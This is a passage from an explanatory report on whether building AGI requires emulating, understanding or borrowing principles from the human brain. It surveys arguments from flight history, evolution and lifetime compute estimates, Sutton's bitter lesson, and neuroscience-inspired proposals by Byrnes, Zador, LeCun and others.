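Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence either way about whether AGI is far off, though many people still take it as a sign that it must be. He writes about "transformative AI", which includes human-level AGI but also, for example, sufficiently powerful research tools.

His argument starts from the principle that an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Even if engineers could build AGI from a simple network ten times the size of a brain, evolution would still have produced a small, intricate, efficient brain, because one ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder. A longer childhood would give an animal more time to learn but also more chances of being eaten, so instincts are safer. Some of the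 brain's complexity may also serve to make animals pursue survival and reproduction rather than to make them clever. People would therefore find a complicated brain whether AGI was easy or hard to build, so finding one should hardly change anyone's estimate of the difficulty.

Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. Engineers built planes even though a sceptic in the late 1800s could have correctly listed many things that birds did and machines didn't, such as flapping, steering without crashing, and soaring for long distances by means nobody understood. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for engines of the period and found that powered flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He concludes that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, and that insight and experiment determined who did it first. He accepts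 that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. But a stronger engine makes a workable design easier to find, because cruder designs will work. He expects larger networks and longer training to have the same effect in AI.

Kokotajlo also says that to repair their argument, sceptics have to name a property of the brain, show that AGI needs it, and show that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't show that engineers need a full account of the brain. Kokotajlo thinks the brain's ability to learn from little data is a better candidate, though when he wrote he wasn't convinced by that case either.

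He considers flight only weak evidence because it is one case, and he would like to see a study of other inventions that had an obvious counterpart in nature. Engineers achieved flight without copying a bird and before anyone fully understood how birds fly. But they did take the wing from birds, and the Wright brothers tested simple models of lift in wind tunnels. Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from planes, since he doubts that engineers are as good at finding abstract principles of intelligence as they were at finding those of flight. Flight counts against the emulation claim and against the need for a complete explanation, but it is also a case where the principles claim held.

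### An advantage that emulation shares

Hanson's main argument for emulation is that a programmer can run a copied brain without understanding how it thinks. A learning system has the same advantage, because, as Turing pointed out, its teacher can be largely ignorant of what happens inside it. Anyone who accepts Hanson's reply to Allen and Greaves already accepts that a machine can be intelligent before its builders can explain its intelligence, so they can't reject machine learning on the grounds that nobody understands intelligence.

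The choice then depends on what each route needs. An emulation needs a detailed scan and an accurate model of every type of cell, while a learning system needs a training method, data and a lot of computing power, all of which companies already have in some form.

Emulation still has one advantage over learning, because the original brain is generally intelligent and a sufficiently faithful copy would be too. A network starts with random weights, and its training is not bound to reproduce any existing general intelligence. Defenders of learning therefore need another reason to think that training can produce general intelligence, and several have looked to evolution.

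### What evolution proves

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec infer that human engineers can probably do the same, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for this. The first is that blind selection solved the problem, so it can't be extremely hard, and engineers will solve it somehow. This argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers.

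Shulman and Bostrom work out roughly what a rerun would cost. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they would have 10²⁴ between them. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so to get through their whole history in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's activity. The computer would then need:

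10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The answer varies enormously with how detailed the models are, and Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The low end looks too low, since the models they mention that need the least computation would give about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶.

Engineers could search more efficiently than evolution, in which much of the selection was for things like immune systems and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they can't say which. A reduction of 25 would bring 10³⁷ down to 10¹², well within reach of the 2012 machine, while a reduction of 5 would leave 10³², far beyond it. The estimate for evolution therefore shows why engineers can't rely on a blind search, but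 not whether a cleverer one would be feasible.

Another problem with using evolution as evidence is that everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. If intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in every 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, exactly as they would if intelligence were common. Evolution's success on Earth therefore can't by itself show that intelligence was easy to produce.

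How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under rival rules, evidence from the fossil record and other species matters more. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever after their lines split from an ancestor resembling a flatworm. In a set of slides, Shulman infers that their level of intelligence is relatively easy to evolve from such an ancestor. But the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might still be very hard, or the ancestor's nervous system might have been a lucky accident. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, and so should make people somewhat more confident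 that human-level AI is feasible.

Evolution refutes the strictest form of the understanding claim, since it produced general intelligence without a theory of it. But it can't refute the principles claim, because it did so by producing a brain, and that is no evidence that a very different design would do as well.

### A lifetime of computing

Engineers with a good enough child program would only have to educate it, without repeating evolution. Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. Kokotajlo considers a similar milestone, when there is enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Shorty, a character in his essay, predicts that human-level AGI will follow within a few years of that milestone.

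To estimate a lifetime's computing, someone first has to estimate how fast the brain computes. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. In this work for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. Thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, so:

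10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. For the brain, one of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning, and gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The table compares the computation used in training with that of a brain over thirty years at the low, central and high rates.

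| Brain's rate, operations per second | Thirty-year total | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |

On the central estimate, developers passed a human lifetime's computing with GPT-4, and even on the highest estimate they had passed it by the time of Grok 4. If these estimates are about right, having less computing to learn with cannot explain the remaining differences between such systems and people.

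But the comparison also counts against a simple version of premise 3. GPT-4 had about twenty lifetimes of computing by the central estimate and still scored only 27% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Either its child program or its education was worse than a child's. A child starts with whatever evolution built into the brain, and the thirty-year total leaves out the computing needed to build it. Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computing is enough to do what a brain does, and a less efficient learner could use far more without reaching the same level.

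The totals don't show whether Shorty was right, either. Kokotajlo's milestone includes both the size of the network and the length of its training, and he deliberately left both vague. A developer can spend 10²⁴ operations on a network much smaller than a brain by training it on more data. Shorty also allowed a "few years" to work out the remaining details, which could include something researchers can learn only by studying the brain.

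### Whose knowledge is in the data

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are large language models, networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. One objection is therefore that they only appear to do without the brain. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that people misread Sutton's essay when they treat such models as proof of it. Researchers stopped writing their own knowledge into programs, but the training data contained a huge amount of other people's knowledge.

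Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go is misleading. A program can produce as many games as needed by playing itself, it can choose which positions to learn from, and the rules always give it a correct result. Text has to be written by people first, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Model-generated text can provide more examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries must still come from people. In the full version on ICLR Blogposts, Rogers adds that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular tests, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns into a program by hand.

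This weakens the claim that nobody specified what a language model can do. When a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, it is giving a fact that somebody wrote down. Premise 2 still stands, because systems like AlphaZero show that learning can produce skill without human examples. But a defender of the premise can't count everything a language model has learned as further proof of it.

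The objection gives much less support to the emulation and understanding claims. A developer who trains a network on a million essays needs the essays, but doesn't need to know how the writers' brains produced them, let alone to scan those brains. Learning from what brains have made depends on them in a different way than copying or explaining them does, and people have already done most of the work it requires by writing things down for their own purposes.

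Rogers's argument bears on AGI at one point, the phrase "data that people can get" in premise 3. She holds that when human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model, the system will always need new contributions from people, because the world keeps changing and rare cases never run out. AGI would then depend on a continuing supply of human work. It might also be able to learn only what people have recorded, unless it could find things out for itself.

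### Learning from people or from experience

Sutton thinks an intelligent machine must find things out for itself, and that language models are the wrong place to start. He told Patel that these models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if they act. An animal tries something, sees the result and adjusts, but a language model in use gets no such correction because its weights stay fixed after training. Sutton also thinks a system without a goal has no standard for right or wrong actions, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because it changes nothing in the world.

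Patel replied that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers gave them the goal of solving problems, so imitation seemed a good base for learning by trial and error. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas a machine has to discover how the physical world responds. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and move on to experience, but he thinks that in practice they have always become attached to the human knowledge and lost to people who did without it.

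On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that work more as Sutton wants. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, a blogger named Andrew agrees with Sutton that babies and animals don't learn by imitating, but defends imitation because a machine that doesn't inherit what evolution and culture have found must use computing power to find it again. Shulman and Bostrom's figures suggest how much computing power that could take. But rather than rerun evolution, Sutton wants researchers to design the learning method, as Turing did, and let the machine learn the rest in its own lifetime.

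By 2026 Sutton was criticizing language models less harshly. In the Sequoia Capital interview he calls them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they let developers use enormous amounts of computing but learn from the internet, which is finite and much smaller than the world. He also says prior knowledge and new learning should work together.

This dispute is about which data a machine should learn from. Sutton doesn't think that anyone must copy or explain a brain first. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but he treats animal learning as "a source of inspiration but not constraint". He proposes engineering solutions to two problems with networks. To stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones, he would give each weight its own learning speed, so that most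 weights barely change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network doesn't run out of variety. He believes a machine that learns continually from experience is within reach.

If he is right, much of the data for premise 3 must come from the machine's own experience, and collecting it can harm people. AlphaZero could lose any number of games against itself without harming anyone, but Rogers points out that a company that let its customer-service chatbot learn by trial and error on the job would be exposing its customers to the chatbot's mistakes.

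## The case that machines must learn the way brains do

Other researchers agree with Sutton that machines should learn their skills, but they lean towards the principles claim and think current systems lack something that brains have. They name different missing ingredients:

- Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, names the learning algorithm of the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, along with inborn signals that tell it what to pursue.
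- Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, names wiring that evolution has built in.
- Brenden Lake and colleagues, who study human thinking, name an early grasp of objects, other minds and causes.
- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, names a model that predicts how the world will change.

Not all of them think that AGI strictly requires the ingredient they propose, or that engineers have to get it from the brain. Zador comes closest to making both claims.

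### What a circuit does and how its cells do it

A cluster of about thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the rhythms that move a lobster's stomach. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades with electrical recordings and computer models, but they still can't fully explain how the rhythms arise. The same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and its composition changes over time.

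In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes points out that an engineer who needs a rhythm can write one line of Python and ignore the lobster. This line would do:

signal = sin(2 × π × time ÷ period)

Byrnes generalises from this case. He thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same thing, even though the way the cells do it may be hopelessly complicated. He compares the brain to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in 1996, by keeping and varying the designs that worked best. It had just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the job it did. It relied partly on stray electrical effects between components, and it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Neurons have many more side effects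 for evolution to exploit.

If Byrnes is right, the understanding claim fails in the form Allen and Greaves gave it, because engineers need only know what the useful circuits compute. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake accurately describes what happens when people try to explain the lobster's neurons, and Byrnes agrees that explaining a human brain that way could take centuries. The principles claim still holds, because a machine that needs a rhythm must have one, whether engineers copy the idea from an animal or reinvent it.

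The lobster is an easy case, though, because anyone can see what a stomach rhythm is for. Nobody can yet write the equivalent lines for the cortex. Byrnes replies that researchers at least know which human abilities they want to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing technology. In a microscopic worm, any quirk of the neurons might be an accident or might save the worm's life in a situation that arises once in five generations. He therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a worm with a hundred neurons. He also thinks researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, but calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and grants that many people who know more neuroscience disagree.

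### A learner and the signals that steer it

Byrnes describes the neocortex as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, builds a predictive model from them, and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he puts the cortex in a "Learning Subsystem" that makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch, like a network that starts with random weights or a memory that starts empty. The much smaller "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that, in his view, this subsystem sets the goals and reward signals for the part that learns. In the Atari system, the network corresponds to the Learning Subsystem and the game score to the Steering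 Subsystem.

Recent whole-brain atlases fit this picture. They show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. One would expect this if the deep structures contain many special-purpose parts and the cortex repeats a few. But counting cell types can't show that the cortex starts without useful knowledge, since a few cell types could still start out wired in a useful pattern.

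Byrnes is much less confident that people can understand the steering part. An instinct might help in 500 situations that ancestral humans met and hurt in another 499, so its purpose would have no neat explanation. His forecast therefore relies on his view that AGI doesn't need the full human set of instincts. He thinks engineers could build AGI without understanding human social instincts, although understanding them would help make it safe.

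To explain why AGI should use the cortex's algorithm, Byrnes compares it to the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into its frequencies. Different people have invented the transform independently, and he would expect aliens to use some version of it, because it is the best method for the job. The brain may likewise have found the best method for working things out and getting things done. He doesn't think this is a strong argument, and many problems have several good solutions. According to Liron Shapira's introduction to their podcast interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau. He thinks the next kind of AI will use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another learns to judge how well things are going. He doesn't think needing a new kind of AI makes AGI distant, since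 deep learning was itself a backwater in the early 2010s.

### Wiring that evolution has built in

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts much more weight on what an animal has at birth. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that inborn wiring lets animals learn the rest quickly.

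Zador was arguing partly against LeCun, who had compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of unsupervised learning. This kind of learning finds structure in data that nobody has labelled, and LeCun hoped that researchers would discover a better algorithm for it that would explain how children learn so quickly. Zador replied that even a very clever algorithm has little data to learn from in a colt's first hours.

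Hunting spiders and walking colts aren't generally intelligent, however, and Zador accepts that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His better examples combine inborn abilities with learning. When rat pups first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, immediately begin to form a map of the space around them. The pups are born with the tendency to make such maps but fill them in from experience. He thinks inborn circuits may help children learn language in the same way.

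### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. There are four kinds, so each can carry two bits of information:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, for the whole brain. If the genome did nothing except describe them, it would have

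6.2 × 10⁹ ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.00004 bits per synapse

The number of synapses is uncertain, but this hardly affects the answer. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* gives 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. These counts put the answer between 0.00002 and 0.00004.

Zador calculates how much information a full list of the human brain's connections would require. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ as the target of a connection takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times what the human genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries. Its genome could hold some 200 million bits, enough to specify all of the worm's wiring.

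Someone who thinks people are born with nearly blank brains can use this arithmetic. If the genome can't list the connections, most of their detail must come from elsewhere, and experience is the obvious source. Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook then looks reasonable. Even if the whole genome were a program for the child's mind, it would be only about six times as long as the program Turing thought people might write by hand.

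Zador starts from the same numbers and argues that the genome must contain rules for wiring, which can be short and still determine a great deal. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a simple grid of any size. Kurzweil made a similar point against Allen, arguing that the brain must reuse a small set of designs. The genome's size limits how much information evolution can build in, but even a small amount may be very useful. That information may also be very hard for engineers to find, even if they know it fits in less than a gigabyte.

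### A small genome for a large network

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether short rules can carry a skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a large network to stand for the brain and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. They gave each unit in the large network a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two units and puts out the strength of the connection between them, so it works as a rule for wiring. The group then repeated a cycle 500 times:

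1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that the small network produces, and start again.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. When the large network was built by the small one's rule, it classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With an even smaller "genome" of 613 numbers, the large network still classified 79% correctly. On the video game BeamRider, the group compressed a network about 3,500-fold, and it still played almost perfectly from its first game.

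So compact rules can encode a skill, at least in small networks, though a human brain would need compression closer to a million-fold. The experiment gives less support to Zador's idea that inborn structure makes learning fast. In a test on colour photographs, the networks with a genome started at 76% accuracy and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level. Starting with rules for digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. The rules did help in some other cases. When Shuvaev and colleagues passed on only the first two layers of the photograph network to a network learning to read house numbers, it learned faster with the compressed version than with a direct copy of the same layers.

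Machine learning also produced the "genome" in this experiment, so its wiring rules were not copied from an animal. Zador himself suggests that training a network combines the roles of evolution and a lifetime's learning, and that engineers might call it "supervised evolution". Engineers already use a network trained on one task as the starting point for another, which gives the second network a kind of inborn knowledge. Zador thinks the genome improves on this because it is small enough to pass on only the most general structure. But if engineers can build the same bottleneck into training, they can give networks inborn structure without finding out how a brain is structured.

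Zador thinks machines must follow the brain more closely because "general" intelligence isn't really general. People want a machine to match a peculiar set of human abilities, and he argues that only a machine with a similar structure can do that. A plane flies faster than a bird, but it can't dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. The argument is weakest where it infers that similar abilities require similar structure, since Byrnes's line of code keeps a rhythm without resembling the lobster's neurons at all.

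Zador also wrote in 2019 that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics olympiad without the cortex-like wiring he recommends. They may still lack some of a child's abilities, but he can no longer treat language and reasoning in general as out of reach for such designs. His other examples, such as building a nest and loading a dishwasher, mostly test physical skill, which matters less for a machine that does intellectual work.

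### Objects, agents and causes

By two months, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to vanish or pass through one another. At about six months, they expect a liquid to get through a barrier that would stop a solid. Infants also expect people and animals to have goals and pursue them efficiently. Lake, Ullman and colleagues call such abilities "start-up software" in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) and argue that a machine needs them to learn as people do. They also want machines that build new ideas from familiar parts, get better at learning as they go, and form models of cause and effect instead of only finding patterns that predict the answer.

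They illustrate the difference with an example in which one figure moves towards a box and another blocks the first. An observer might use a simple cue, that anyone who blocks someone else is bad. But if the box contains something dangerous and the first figure doesn't know, the second is helping. If the first figure knows and wants it anyway, the second isn't helping. A list of cues needs a new exception for each case, like the hand-written spam filter. An observer who thinks about what each figure wants and knows can handle all of them with the same few ideas.

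Lake and colleagues suggest that people reason about physics by running something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. They compare this with PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers trained to judge whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. PhysNet did as well as people on photographs of real towers, but it could answer only that question. A person can also say what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or bumped the table.

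Lake and colleagues leave open whether engineers must write notions of objects and goals into the machine. They say a "core ingredient" may be inborn, learned or a mixture, and that a network might acquire it from earlier experience with related tasks. A developer could therefore accept their whole list of abilities that a human-like learner should have and still hope that enough training will supply them. They also limit their argument to AI inspired by human thinking, and they call other approaches perfectly reasonable.

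LeCun (2022) makes a related proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He wants a machine to have a world model, a learned component that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can compare plans before it acts. His argument is mostly about engineering. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on unpredictable details. When a car drives past a tree, its planner must predict whether the vehicle ahead will brake, but not how each leaf will move. LeCun would therefore train one network to summarize each scene and another to predict the next scene's summary from the current one.

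He also includes a part that designers would fix in advance, which measures something like the machine's discomfort and so gives it basic drives. It resembles Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, and LeCun compares several of his components with parts of the brain. But his reasons for wanting a world model don't depend on anything learned from studying brains. If he is right, language models alone won't become AGI, but that wouldn't make neuroscience necessary.

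### Proposals from 2026

Some researchers have more recently argued that AI should match the brain more closely. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, thinks AI researchers went wrong when they followed Rosenblatt in storing knowledge as adjustable weights. He proposes networks in which each unit is either on or off and only about 1% are on at once. These networks learn by switching connections on, without backpropagation. The central algorithm takes about fifty lines of code, and he suggests that the neocortex and the cerebellum both run versions of it.

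Overmann expects this approach to use far less energy and to learn new skills more quickly. But he accepts that deep learning, with some additions, may produce systems that pass AGI tests that measure only what a machine can do. He doesn't think such systems would be truly intelligent, because he measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new skill. If AGI means the ability to do a wide range of intellectual work, as it does in this report, he has conceded that it may not need the brain's principles.

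By contrast, Page (2026) argues in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* that AI should take from biology the functions that every adaptive system must have, "not the brain's neural design". Jonathan Page, whose affiliations include the company Predaptic, began his search for these functions by asking whether an amoeba could perform them. He identified six, including judging whether something is good or bad for the system and telling the system apart from its surroundings. He suggests that a lack of these functions may explain faults in AI such as made-up answers, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. An amoeba has no brain, so even if he is right, engineers would be borrowing from life in general.

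In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly sets three conditions for a theory of cortical learning. Known circuits must be able to carry out the learning it describes, it must explain in detail how each mechanism works, and it must approximate a powerful, general learning algorithm already "known to scale to human-level intelligence". Allen and Greaves expected engineers to learn what to build from brain science, whereas O'Reilly tests a theory of the brain partly by whether it matches a method that works at scale.

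### Does the cortex run one learning algorithm?

How much engineers might have to borrow from the brain depends on how uniform the cortex is. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation on different inputs. If so, discovering that operation might supply most of what Byrnes is looking for. If the cortex instead contains many specialised devices, intelligence may be closer to the large collection of tools that Hanson describes.

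The most striking evidence for a common algorithm comes from experiments on ferrets. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally serves hearing. Cells in the auditory cortex then responded to light, and some preferred lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the group reported that rewired ferrets could use this cortex to see. They had trained the animals to go to one side for a sound and the other for a light, and when a light reached only the rewired pathway, the animals went to the side they had learned for light.

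However, the ferrets' vision was less sharp than normal, and the cells in the rewired cortex were arranged in a less orderly way. So the same tissue can learn to handle a different sense, but its original wiring still makes some difference. Zador reports that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, with some peculiarities in each. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* says researchers once thought that every column of cortex had the same number of neurons, but better counts showed that the density varies between species, areas and layers.

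The cortex has specialised regions, but general learning can produce them with a little inborn guidance about where to look. One patch of cortex responds especially to faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble recognising them. Zador adds that monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them, which suggests that evolution built something in. But in 2017 Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported, in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*, that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face patches. Literate people also have a region that specialises in written words, and writing is much too recent for evolution to have produced this region. The evidence favours something like Byrnes's picture over either a blank cortex or a cortex full of separate inborn devices, although it doesn't reveal the algorithm.

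### What neuroscience has given AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who trained as a neuroscientist, has made the best-known case that AI should keep borrowing from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues say brain research can suggest new algorithms, and can reassure engineers about an existing one if the brain turns out to use something similar. They thought machines still lacked, among other things, an intuitive grasp of the physical world, efficient learning and the ability to plan by imagining outcomes. But they call biological plausibility a guide, not a strict requirement. They are arguing that brain research is useful, and the history of AI supports that better than it supports any claim that brain research is necessary.

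Convolution is the clearest example of an idea borrowed from the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex into a layered network in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun trained a network of this kind with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Zador takes convolution's success as a sign that the cortex contains more such useful constraints. Later work suggests that even this one was dispensable. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, which lacks a convolutional network's sliding filters. With about a million training images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million, it matched or beat them, so the borrowed assumption reduced the data needed but could be replaced by more data.

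The Atari network stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, because successive screens are so alike that training on them in order works badly. DeepMind described this method, called replay, as biologically inspired because the hippocampus also replays past experience. But Long-Ji Lin had already used it in 1992 to train simulated agents, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

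Reinforcement learning grew partly out of the study of how animals learn from reward, and it has since helped explain how brains learn. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that certain monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. This change in firing resembles the correction the Atari program makes when it compares its estimate with a target. Engineers had worked out this kind of rule before neuroscientists recognised it in the recordings.

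The transformer came from a practical problem in machine translation. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that compares all the words at once, so that chips could do the work in parallel. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that grew out of a university course, say that the transformer's attention mechanism mirrors processes in the cortex. Even if it does, a resemblance noticed afterwards doesn't show that the idea came from neuroscience. *Where are the cores in this thing?*, a commentary by the neurobiologist Gardner, describes today's successful networks as "effective but non-neuromorphic", meaning that they don't follow the layout of real neurons. Gardner still hopes that the brain's methods could improve them.

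Neuroscience has supplied some good ideas, but the most important recent one came from elsewhere. Supporters of the principles claim can reply that no AGI exists yet, so the missing ingredient may be another idea from neuroscience. That is possible, but past borrowing from neuroscience can't show that engineers will need to borrow again.

### Networks that resemble brain recordings

Trained networks sometimes come to resemble brains in ways nobody designed. In *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed thousands of images to monkeys and artificial networks. They fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the responses recorded from each monkey neuron, then tested the fit on images they had left out. The networks that were better at recognising objects were generally better at predicting the neurons'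 responses. The best one accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained in a high-level visual area, although the group hadn't fitted its layers to neural data.

In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues made a similar comparison between 43 language models and brain recordings of people reading or listening. Models that predicted the next word better generally also predicted the brain's responses better, and on some recordings the best model came close to the highest possible score. The group took this as evidence that the brain's language system also works by prediction.

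Critics doubt that a good score means the network and the brain work alike. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) points out that different features go together in ordinary pictures. Elephants have both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, so a network that relies on skin texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which feature a network uses, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other, for example by giving a cat's outline the texture of an elephant. In controlled experiments like this, the networks often behave very differently from people.

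The scores for language can also be misleading. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a moment apart look alike. If researchers shuffle the moments before dividing them into training and test sets, a model can score well by filling in the gaps between neighbours. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that, with shuffled data, a predictor that used only how close together the moments were did better than the language models. Schrimpf and colleagues also found that some models predicted brain responses fairly well before any training, so a good score doesn't always reflect what a model has learned.

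Even a real resemblance would be awkward evidence for the principles claim, because the networks learned by backpropagation, and nobody has shown that the brain uses it. If the networks came to represent images and sentences much as people do, engineers would have reproduced part of what the brain does without copying its learning rule, just by giving them a similar task and enough examples.

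## The case that learning from examples cannot reach human-like intelligence

Some critics argue that learning from examples could never produce a human-like mind, even with better networks and more data. They base their arguments on mathematics or physics rather than the faults of current systems, so building a more impressive system wouldn't necessarily refute them. The arguments build on an older result about learners that make no assumptions.

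### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a learner must find a rule that assigns yes or no to each string of three bits (ones and zeros). There are eight such strings, and the learner has seen the right answers for seven. Two rules fit those answers, one with yes for the eighth string and the other with no. If every rule is equally likely, the learner can only guess the eighth answer.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. On average over all possible rules, every learning method does equally badly on cases it hasn't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the average error rate as (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, that is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

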